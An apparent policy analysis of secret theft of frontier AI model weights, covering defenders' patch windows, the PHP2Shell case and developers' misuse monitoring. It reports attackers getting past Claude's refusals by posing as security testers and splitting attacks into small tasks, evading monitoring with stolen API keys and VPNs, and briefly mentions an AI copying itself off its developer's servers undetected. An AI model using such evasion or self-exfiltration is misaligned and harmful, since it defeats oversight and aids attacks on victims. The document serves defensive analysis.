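Stealing the weights also doesn't give the thief the ability to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights from algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company two years behind on technique needs about eight times as much computing power to reach the same result.

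Someone who steals insights can therefore keep gaining after the theft, which L − s does not capture. In practice, stealing weights and stealing insights overlap, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Banerjee also expects that an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's technical secrets.

### Who would want to keep it quiet?

Some thieves would use the weights in ways that expose the theft. A thief might sell access to the stolen model through a public API. Banerjee doubts that this would work, since a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price, and the developer could easily recognise its own model. For example, the developer might have trained the model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase, which it could then type into the suspicious service. Activists who believe that AI should be open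 to everyone might simply publish the weights. Defenders would then lose the rest of their lead, but they would know they had lost it.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both leaks became known because the weights appeared online.

A government that steals a model for its own hackers has good reason to keep the theft secret. Its targets will go on behaving as before, it avoids a diplomatic row, and the developer doesn't tighten security. The same goes for a thief who wants to speed up AI research. Banerjee's example is an unreleased model that makes such research five times faster, which a lagging country could use to leap ahead. Banerjee also mentions that an AI system could steal itself by copying itself to machines outside its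 developer's control, which would also work only while nobody noticed.

A thief who sells the weights to another state reveals the theft to the buyer, but neither side would want anyone else to know. Banerjee says the weights could sell for over $100 million but doubts they are worth that much.

Commercial distillation is a mixed case because the thief would hide the stolen model but sell smaller models trained on it. Defenders would see a capable new product without learning where its ability came from.

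States are the thieves most likely to get past the leading companies' security, and their main motives give them reason to keep a theft secret. It therefore makes sense to plan for that case.

### What the dates leave out

The lost lead, L − s, depends only on dates. If everyone expected an open-weight match in month 6, a match in month 2 and a theft of the weights in month 2 both take away four months. The formula leaves out what defenders learn and what the developer can see.

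The calculation also leaves out how defenders use their time. Losing four months early in a window, when most of the backlog remains, could do more harm than losing four months after defenders have fixed the worst flaws. Defenders can speed up in month 2 only if they learn that attackers have caught up. Otherwise, they will keep planning for month 6.

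## What goes wrong when defenders do not know the window has closed?

If a window expected to last six months closes in the second month, defenders who find out can surge, while those who don't will keep to the old schedule. To surge is to speed up repairs because the danger is known to be present.

The size of this difference depends on how much faster defenders can work when alarmed and how much work they leave until the end when they feel safe. An emergency in October 2026 gives some evidence on both.

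### What an alarm sets off

PHP, a programming language, runs more than 70% of all websites by some estimates. On 21 October its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The fullest history of the repair is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers.

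In 2024 a developer working through the results of an outside audit noticed the first signs of one of the flaws, which occurs when a request hits PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment. The team could imagine an attack but found no way to carry one out. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus but could not agree on a fix, and few of its developers knew that part of the code well. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls a structural failure.

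On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an attacker could use the fault to run code. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. From 11 August the repair was the top priority for all of the foundation's security staff. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock, and the fix came out ten weeks after the first report. The team had known about the underlying fault since 2024, but its view of the danger changed in August.

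Other things besides fear also sped up the work. The foundation had created an additional security team in May and hired people in July and September, and the August reports gave developers a concrete attack to test their fixes against. It is therefore unclear how much of the speedup came from the alarm, but the timing is hard to explain without it.

The maintainers had planned to publish the fixes on 22 October. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that rumours spread on social media two days before that date, and that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, but could not publish at once because they were still packaging the fix. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), the developer Daniel Scherzer pushed the final changes at 6:30 in the morning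 after four hours of sleep.

Website owners reacted even faster than the maintainers. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that many sites went offline as a precaution before the patches existed. Others disconnected while their administrators installed the fix, as Malwarebytes' *PHP2Shell* (2026) explained to visitors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update immediately and to consider going offline if they couldn't, according to Heaton (2026), in *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*, a notice from a small consultancy.

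Shutting a site down works at once and needs no patch, but the owner loses visitors and sales, so hardly anyone does it without believing that attackers are close. It therefore depended on the alarm more than any other response in October did.

### Sixty-four days without a warning

Earlier in the year, users of cPanel, a widely deployed program that hosting companies use to manage their customers' websites, had no such alarm. On 28 April hosting providers took it offline because of a critical flaw, assuming that someone had only just discovered it. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that one provider, KnownHost, had seen attempts to exploit the flaw from 23 February. For those 64 days, attackers could break into servers whose operators had no reason to look for an intrusion.

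Hosting companies could have disconnected the software in February, as they did in April, if they had known that somebody was attacking it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also needed to know, because it keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. While the attacks were secret, it could not add the cPanel flaw and set a deadline for federal agencies to deal with it. When it did, it gave them until 3 May, a matter of days after the public warning.

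Before April, cPanel's users had no patch, so even with a warning they could only have switched the software off. Defenders in a window like Project Glasswing's already have long lists of flaws to work through, so they could respond to news of a stolen model by working faster.

### A toy model of the cost of secrecy

A small calculation can show how these facts fit together. The numbers are invented for illustration.

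If the backlog at the start of the window is 1 and defenders repair one sixth of it each month, the unrepaired share after t months is 1 − t/6. Suppose an attacker gains the capability after two months, when two thirds of the backlog remains. Exposure is the unrepaired share added up over the time an attacker can exploit it, so leaving the entire backlog open to an attacker for one month counts as one backlog-month. On a graph of the unrepaired share over time, exposure is the area under the line from the attacker's arrival onward.

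If defenders know about the attacker and triple their pace, they repair half of the original backlog each month and finish the remaining two thirds in 1⅓ months. The area under the backlog curve is a triangle of ½ × ⅔ × 1⅓, or about 0.44 backlog-months. If they don't know, they keep to their schedule and take four months, finishing at the end of month 6. The area is then ½ × ⅔ × 4, or about 1.33 backlog-months.

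Secrecy adds about 0.89 backlog-months of exposure. The attacker has the same capability from the same date in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what defenders didn't know.

More generally, let r be the share unrepaired when the attacker arrives, m the months left on an even schedule, and k the surge factor, meaning how many times faster defenders work once alarmed. Exposure is r × m / 2 if they don't know and r × m / 2k if they do. For an even schedule the ratio of the two is therefore k, whatever the date of the theft. The cost of secrecy is the difference, (r × m / 2) × (1 − 1/k):

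| Surge factor k | Exposure if defenders know | Exposure if they don't | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no surge possible) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

The top row matters most to the argument. If defenders are already working as fast as they can, an alarm changes nothing, and by this measure a secret theft leaves them no worse off than a public release. Anyone who thinks secrecy matters has to show that k is greater than 1.

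A late alarm recovers only part of the loss. If defenders learn of the theft after one month and then triple their pace, exposure is about 0.83, and the alarm recovers a little over half of the 0.89 loss. If they learn after two months, roughly the length of the silence over cPanel, exposure is about 1.11, and the alarm recovers only a quarter.

The calculation treats all flaws as equally harmful and assumes that an attacker can use any of them at once. It also measures time in months and does not account for the number of attackers, so it is not enough by itself to compare one thief with the thousands of people who might download an open-weight model.

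### When the hard repairs come last

Assuming an even pace of repair overstates defenders' early progress, since people with a distant deadline often start slowly. If the share repaired after t months is (t/6)², most of the work happens near the end, and eight ninths of the backlog remains after two months.

If the theft stays secret, exposure is the area under 1 − t²/36 from month 2 to month 6, which is 4 − 208/108, or about 2.07 backlog-months. That is more than 50% higher than on the even schedule. If defenders know about the theft and speed up to the same pace as before, half of the original backlog per month, they finish in under two months and exposure is about 0.79. Secrecy therefore adds about 1.28 backlog-months of exposure, compared with 0.89 on the even schedule.

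A team that can rely on its deadline might sensibly leave work until late in the window. Tools improve in the meantime, so a flaw that takes a week to fix in month 1 may take a day in month 5, and a patch that has had more testing breaks fewer things. This schedule becomes dangerous when a secret theft ends the window early, because the team has left its largest repairs for months when an attacker is already at work.

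### Do defenders pace their work by a date?

Nobody seems to have measured whether defenders slow down when they believe they have time, so the evidence has to come from how they plan and from individual cases.

Defenders can easily turn official estimates, such as AISI's lag or Anthropic's forecast, into deadlines, but both estimates refer to models that other developers build and don't allow for someone copying the original. Expert reassurance can mislead in the same way. In SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, written before GLM-5.3 appeared, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep praises GLM-5.2 for detecting flaws but doubts that any open-weight model is close to Mythos at writing exploits. That was a fair reading of the public models, but a manager might easily have taken it to mean that attackers did not have the skill.

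The record of Project Glasswing is evidence against this. By late May, maintainers had patched few of the reported open-source flaws, but they took two weeks on average to patch a serious one, far less than the conventional 90 days. That average presumably covers only finished repairs, so it leaves out the slowest ones. Even so, maintainers don't seem to have been waiting for a deadline. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, which suggests they had a backlog. A warning may do little to speed up people who are already busy.

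PHP's developers took months over one repair, with no deadline, because they saw no way for an attacker to exploit the flaw. A covert theft would make that kind of judgment wrong in the cases that matter, since whoever holds the stolen model may easily exploit a flaw that nobody could exploit in 2024.

Once the developers took the flaw seriously, they kept it secret while they prepared the fix and planned to announce it on 22 October. This is normal practice, and it gave large hosts and security companies time to get ready. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination in which firms such as Wiz and Cloudflare prepared protections ahead of the announcement. But the arrangement relies on attackers not finding the flaw in the meantime. Calif had found it using GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI and Wiz independently reached the same root cause, all within two weeks. Someone with a stolen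 model of similar ability might well have found it in August.

Someone apparently had an exploit before the announcement. On Amazon's security blog, CJ Moses reported an attempt against one of Amazon's decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the public learned of the flaws. The attempt came from an address on a commercial anonymising network, so the person behind it is hard to identify. It may have been an attacker who found the flaw independently, or someone who had heard about it from one of the many people who already knew. On the day of the release, *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that AI had found the flaw before attackers did. That claim now looks less certain.

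The attempt shows, on a small scale, how defenders can keep to a schedule after attacks have begun. When the maintainers announced the coming release on 20 October, they reserved the right to publish sooner if details leaked or evidence of attacks appeared (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). Amazon's logs already held such evidence from three days earlier, but it became public only after the release. Because the fix was not ready to ship on the 20th, an earlier warning might have gained only a day or two, though website owners could have gone offline sooner.

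Defenders also had more work to do after patching. Heaton repeats Amazon's advice to look for intrusions dating back to 17 October, not just from the day they patched. A patch doesn't remove an intruder who has already used the flaw, and defenders who don't know when the danger began can't tell how far back to look.

### How much faster can defenders work?

The PHP case shows that a surge is possible but has several limits, and the first is the supply of specialists. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, who read each report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps with sorting, but a person makes each decision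 and works on each patch. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, presents Scherzer's appointment as a short-term measure to cope with the flood of AI-assisted reports. Six weeks later Scherzer pushed the emergency fix on four hours of sleep, which suggests that PHP had few people in reserve.

Installing patches is a separate problem. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to get updates. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. Suppose half of the toy backlog is like this and stays open until month 6 whatever anyone does. That half adds two backlog-months of exposure in both cases, which brings the totals to about 2.22 if defenders know and 2.67 if they don't. Tripling the pace now cuts exposure by only a factor of 1.2, and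 the extra exposure from secrecy halves to 0.44.

Companies that clean up after break-ins also ran short of people in the autumn. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, describes staff overwhelmed by attacks, new vulnerabilities and false alarms. EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) reports that the response firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as in the first six months of the year, though other firms told the site their workload was close to last year's. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) cites an NBC News report of organisations that sought emergency help and did not get it. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks think security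 teams will need structural changes to handle the work.

Lambert is more optimistic and sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, because people and money are moving to where the danger is. He has a point, since any surge exhausts responders. But the strain also means that k is smaller when everyone surges at once. One hosting company that gets a private warning can hire outside specialists the same day, whereas an open release sends companies everywhere to the same few firms. The surge after the window closes publicly is therefore probably weaker than the best a single team could achieve.

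A factor of 3 is probably too high for the internet as a whole, but it may be too low for a small project that suddenly gets funding and full-time developers. PHP's repair had stalled and was then finished, a change that no multiple describes well.

Defenders can also reduce exposure without repairing anything faster. They can disconnect a system, put a filter in front of it or block the pages an attack would come through. Suppose the pace of repair cannot rise at all, so that k = 1, but an alarm leads defenders to switch off a third of the unrepaired systems until they can fix them. Exposure falls from 1.33 to 0.89. The top row of the table includes only repairs, so it understates the value of an alarm. This is the stronger reason to think that secrecy harms defenders even when maintainers are already working as fast as they can.

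### Planning without an alarm

Defenders can assume from the first day that a theft may happen or may already have happened, and plan their work accordingly, without waiting for news of one. Nobody knows the true chance. If it were 3% a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one theft in six months would be 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. Most teams could ignore that risk in any given week, but it is high enough to change the order of a six-month plan.

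Suppose a team front-loads its work, so that the unrepaired share after t months is (1 − t/6)². It starts at twice the even pace and slows down as it goes. The schedules compare as follows, with a theft after two months in the middle columns. In the last column the theft can come at any time, at 3% a month, and stays secret:

| Schedule | Unrepaired after 2 months | Exposure if defenders don't know | Exposure if they know and surge | Average exposure at a 3% monthly chance of theft |
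|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-loaded | 44% | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Even | 67% | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Back-loaded | 89% | 2.07 | 0.79 | 0.26 |

The averages are small because in most cases no theft occurs. Front-loading halves the average exposure compared with an even schedule, and cuts the extra exposure that secrecy causes after a theft in month 2 from about 0.9 backlog-months to 0.4. It works well against the outdated deadline, because the team has far less left to do when the deadline moves without its knowledge. It only partly makes up for the missing alarm, because the team still won't know when to switch things off or start looking for intruders.

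A team may get some of this benefit without extra staff, because some flaws can do more harm than others. If a fifth of the backlog accounts for half of the possible harm, a team that works at an even pace and takes those flaws first will finish them in a little over a month. After two months, 42% of the harm remains, compared with 67% if the team takes flaws in random order. But harm is hard to judge correctly. The PHP team had a flaw in some of the most exposed software on the internet and set it aside for other issues whose impact was clearer. A team that expects attackers to have better tools than its own would have to give some priority to flaws that look serious but have no known method of attack.

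Working faster at the start has drawbacks, most obviously more mistakes. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November PHP fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which resulted from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell. People who knew the code had spent ten weeks on that repair. Teams that rush out hundreds of patches in the first month should expect more such failures, along with outages caused by patches that break working systems.

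Each published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. WordPress, the software behind many PHP websites, released an emergency patch on Friday 17 July, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Sites that installed the patch at once were safer, but the others were in more danger than before. If maintainers publish fixes sooner but website owners install them no faster, front-loading can move risk from the maintainers' backlog to the owners'.

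Coordinated preparation is meant to soften this. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI drew on the PHP case for a five-stage plan for repairing flaws found by AI. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, so that hosts and security firms can protect their customers before the details come out. But every organisation that knows can leak. In October one company, Chainguard, published software containing the PHP fix before the agreed time, and the PHP Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while ordinary users were still waiting for it.

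A team that has worked at full pace since the first month tires and has less to give when a real alarm comes, so front-loading the work lowers the surge factor later. This is a reason to keep some capacity in reserve. Secrecy does the most harm here, because a reserve is useful only to defenders who know when to use it.

Lastly, managers have to accept the expense without visible evidence that it is justified, and even a public alarm leaves room for doubt. By 26 October one research group had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, and a researcher had captured 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had set up as easy targets. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no widespread exploitation. That may be because the repairs and shutdowns worked, or because the attack was harder than feared. In December, Irei (2026)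 was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. A security team that wants to work at that intensity because of an assumed 3% will have a harder time persuading anyone.

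## What does a developer stop seeing when misuse moves to a stolen copy?

The developer of a closed model can see what an attacker asks it for, even while the attacker is still choosing targets and building tools. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish accounts of the misuse they find this way, which give managers who doubt the danger some of their evidence that it is real. When a thief runs a stolen copy privately, the developer has no record of the requests.

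### From a logged request to a warned victim

The fullest public example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary hacking tools and used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, breaking into a handful of them.

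To get past Claude's trained refusals, the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. They also split the attack into small, routine-looking jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. A filter that judges requests one at a time is poorly suited to catching this, and the group went unnoticed long enough to start its campaign. Its sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group was sending thousands of requests, several every second, which no person could do by hand.

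Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the operation reached. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved the classifiers that flag hacking and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. All of this started from the logs, without which Anthropic would not have known which accounts to ban or whom to warn.

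The logs also showed how the attack worked. From the number and timing of the requests, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Claude took in far more data than it wrote, a sign that it was sifting through stolen files. It also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that turned out not to work. An investigator at one of the target companies might have seen the failed logins, but could not have known that a model had invented the passwords.

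Developers can also see preparation that never touches a victim's network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan, used Claude to search for new flaws around the clock. The model took apart the software of network appliances, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the group's own lab. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker) in a month. The group also found unknown flaws in a major product that companies install to detect intrusions.

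A developer that sees this kind of work can warn the makers of the affected products before anyone uses the exploits. With a stolen copy, the same research would take place on the thief's machines, and outsiders would first learn of it when the thief attacked someone, if at all. For defenders with a long backlog, the biggest loss is probably this advance notice of which flaws attackers have found.

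A developer can also share what it has seen. Anthropic's 2026 account includes indicators of compromise, which are traces that other defenders can use to recognise an attacker, such as the internet addresses the attacks came from. A company that has never used Claude can search its own records for these traces.

### Connecting the pieces of a propaganda campaign

Some operations leave many public traces that nobody can connect without the developer's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian.

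The Russian operators ran a fake institute, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the institute recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. A reader of its website would have found no Russians and little AI-written text.

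OpenAI could see more because the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The reports listed what the operators thought they had achieved, and OpenAI investigated how much of it was true. False stories placed in established news outlets seemed to have reached more people than fake social media accounts had. The Iranian operators used this method too, producing nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

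Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes a Chinese campaign that posted short comments on X and placed long articles on Latin American news sites. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said the company could not have linked the comments to the articles without seeing how the operators used its AI.

Nobody would steal a model like Mythos Preview to write propaganda, because weaker models can do that. But a government that had stolen a good model for another purpose would have good reason to use it for office work too. Its staff could then write their reports to superiors on a private machine, leaving investigators like Nimmo with only the articles and comments as evidence.

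### How attackers hide from a developer

If monitoring caught very little, losing it would cost very little, so its weaknesses matter here.

Many attackers use someone else's access. An API key is a code that identifies a customer's software to the developer's servers, and anyone who copies it can send requests in that customer's name. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist scanned public software packages for exposed keys, then switched between the keys so that the requests blended in with their owners' normal traffic. Anthropic reports that this campaign, against European political parties, media and think tanks, ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks and broke into a French retail chain, among others.

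Brokers also sell stolen keys to unofficial resellers, who offer cheap access to Claude and replace each key when its allowance runs out. The developer sees requests that appear to come from the key's owner, but the person sending them is two or three steps removed. Faking a location is even simpler. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, but some Russian accounts it banned in August 2026 had got in through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how these accounts promoted a self-described expert community in Israel.

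Attackers also split their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could see little beyond the prompts. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. For example, a report from Anthropic helped OpenAI link one operation to a group it had already disrupted.

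Finally, developers choose what to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the logs to see what they omitted. Both companies have a commercial interest in appearing watchful, since monitoring is one of the main advantages they can claim over open-weight rivals.

Even late detection is very useful, though, because the developer can reconstruct what happened from the logs. Anthropic could trace the French-speaking activist's campaign in some detail despite the stolen keys. The activist had exploited an undocumented flaw in WordPress to create administrator accounts on at least four websites, copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. A victim who did not know about the backups might clean everything else and still be infected again.

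A developer loses more visibility and control when someone steals the weights than when someone steals an API key. The owner of a stolen key may notice the bill, and the developer can cancel the key and review what the thief did with it. If the developer learns that someone copied the weights six months ago, it cannot disable the copy and has no record of how the thief used it in that time.

### "Dark models" and the Taiwan intrusion

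Defenders can already no longer see some AI-assisted hacking, even when no model has been stolen. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks using models from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the Chinese companies do not report criminal use of their products. Lee, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites research by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5. The firm found that hacking groups tied to the Chinese state had more than doubled their number of attacks after handing work to DeepSeek and other open-weight models. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, according to OODA Loop's *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*.

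Lee complains about companies that keep quiet, but a company can report only what it can see. If a hacker uses DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek could log the activity and publish it, and governments could press it to do so. If the hacker runs a downloaded copy of the weights, DeepSeek knows no more about the activity than anyone else. The same would be true of an American company whose weights had been stolen, however willing it was to report.

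An intrusion in Taiwan shows what evidence investigators have in such cases. Over four days in early July 2026, hackers used up to eight AI agents against Taiwanese government networks. The agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The Israeli security firm Dream published its research in August, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an intrusion had taken place. Some experts objected to press descriptions of the attack as fully autonomous. In SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, Kevin Surace of the security company TokenCore points out that people still chose the targets and set up the software.

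Dream recovered the attackers' own workspace, 160 MB in about 1,400 files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Even with this unusually good evidence, Lee reports, Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes the models as open source. That may well be right, but Lee's account establishes only that the two frameworks that ran the agents were open source, and such frameworks can usually be connected to a closed model just as easily.

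The attack closely resembled the one Anthropic had uncovered ten months earlier. In both cases, the hackers got past the model's refusals by presenting the attack as an authorised security test, and left most of the work to agents. In the earlier case, Anthropic could say which accounts had taken part, what they had asked for and whom it held responsible. Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that neither the Taiwanese government nor Dream would confirm where the hackers came from, although experts suspected China. Politics may partly explain their refusal, but nobody had a provider's records to settle the question.

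Nothing suggests that the attackers in Taiwan used a stolen model. If anything, their cover story suggests they did not, since a thief who had removed the model's refusals would not have needed one. But investigators who cannot identify the model cannot rule out a stolen one. During a defensive window, they could easily mistake the first attack with a stolen copy for another attack with an open-weight model.

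### A misuse report with a case missing

All the hacking operations described in Anthropic's 2026 account used the company's less powerful models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The company found no malicious activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models except one case of distillation.

The period covered includes the entire window from Mythos Preview in April to GLM-5.3 in August. If somebody had copied the weights of Mythos Preview in June and used them against dozens of companies, Anthropic would have published the same finding. It would have been correct about use through Anthropic's servers, but a security team would naturally have taken it as evidence of what attackers were doing with Mythos, and they would have been misled.

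The gap would be hard to spot in the developer's misuse reports. Suppose a developer uncovers 20 operations in half a year, and one of the groups responsible then gets a stolen copy of the model. If nothing else changes, the next report lists 19. Nobody would read much into that, and anyone who noticed the group's absence would probably conclude that banning it had worked. The missing group is also likely to be one of the most dangerous, because few groups are skilled enough to steal weights from a leading company.

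Developers have no independent count of misuse to check against. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that AI-enabled crime such as scams and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited. Secret espionage must be even harder to count.

How much more a theft would hide from developers depends on where the thief would otherwise have worked. No developer could see a state group that already ran DeepSeek on its own machines, so a stolen copy of Mythos would make that group more capable but no harder to see. Lee's evidence suggests that many Chinese groups are in this position. But Anthropic was still catching suspected state groups on its servers in 2026, years after free open-weight models became available. One fits descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. These groups knew that Anthropic bans hackers and publishes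 what it finds, and they presumably accepted the risk because Claude was better or more convenient than the alternatives. A stolen copy would give them the better model without that risk, so the groups Anthropic most needs to watch would have the most reason to leave its servers.

### Closed, open and stolen copies compared

Releasing an open-weight model of equal ability would have much the same effect. AISI points out that once weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use and ban users. In terms of monitoring alone, a secret theft is therefore worse than a rival's closed model but no worse than an open release.

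In practice, some users of open-weight models remain visible, because they rent access from the model's maker or from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that Z.ai can guard its own hosted service. A careless criminal may well use the hosted version, and the host could log the requests if it chose to. The possibilities differ as follows:

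| Where the attacker runs the model | Who could see the requests | Who could ban the attacker | What defenders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer's API | The developer | The developer | That the model exists, and what misuse the developer reports |
| A rival's API | The rival | The rival | That an equal model exists, and any misuse the rival reports |
| Open weights on a host's servers | The host | The host, but the attacker can move to another | That the model exists, and how weak its safeguards are |
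| Open weights on the attacker's machines | Nobody else | Nobody | The same, and that much of its use is out of sight |
| Stolen weights on the thief's machines | Nobody else | Nobody | Nothing about the copy |

The bottom two rows differ only in the last column. After an open release, outsiders can study the model and measure how easily its safeguards fail, as several testers did with GLM-5.3. Everyone also knows that nobody monitors its use. A company that reads Anthropic's account of misuse in October can bear in mind that some attackers have switched to GLM-5.3, where Anthropic cannot see them. A secret theft creates the same blind spot, but neither Anthropic nor its readers would know to allow for it.

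The developer of an open-weight model can also prepare for losing control, because it decides when that happens. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that before releasing a model, such developers should describe in detail the skill, money, organisation and persistence of the attackers they are worried about, so that tests can match those attackers. This matters more for open weights because the developer can't correct a mistake after release. A company that expects to keep its model on its own servers can rely partly on filters and account checks, which a theft would take away.

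A developer knows its own model better than anyone, so in one respect it is better placed to help after a theft than after a rival's open release. It could tell investigators what the model's attacks tend to look like and which kinds of flaw it finds most easily. It could also give partners the same model to test their defences against, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It could do all this without seeing the thief's requests, but a developer that doesn't suspect a theft has little reason to offer such help to the victims of an unexplained attack.

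### Traces on the victims' networks

An attacker who uses a stolen model still has to break into systems, which leaves evidence. SecureWorld reports that the monitoring units of Taiwan's digital ministry noticed unusual activity in July without help from any AI company. Investigators may recover malware, stolen passwords or, as Dream did, the attackers' working files. Decoy servers such as Amazon's, which recorded an early attempt on the PHP flaws, work the same way whichever model the attacker uses.

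Police can also act against an attacker's equipment. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains behind a scanning tool and a relay network that a Chinese contractor group had used. Investigators had something to seize because the scanner's machines all reported to central addresses. Lee notes that people built this system years before anyone thought of giving such work to an AI agent. The group had been active since May 2018, which shows how slow this kind of enforcement can be.

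Evidence of this sort arrives later than a developer's logs would, usually after the intruder is inside, and it is losing some of its value. When defenders publish the traces of an attack, the attacker has to replace the tools they identify, which used to take time and money. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 account had automated this work. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until they no longer did. Another group, SilkParasite, also uses AI to develop malware faster. The security firm Bitdefender exposed its tools, which would once have set the group back significantly, but Lawfare expects only a brief delay now.

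In the Russian case, Anthropic could disrupt the rebuilding because the group was using Claude for it. Banning the accounts took Claude away, at least until the group found another model. If the group had been running a stolen copy, defenders could still have detected its malware one version at a time, but the agents could have kept replacing it.

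## What happened when secret hacking tools and keys were stolen before?

Nobody has confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights, so the closest evidence on how long such a theft might stay hidden comes from thefts of other secrets that gave access to many computers at once. Three cases are well documented: the thefts of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), a key that protected Microsoft's email service, and the source code of network equipment made by the American company F5.

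### The NSA's Windows tools

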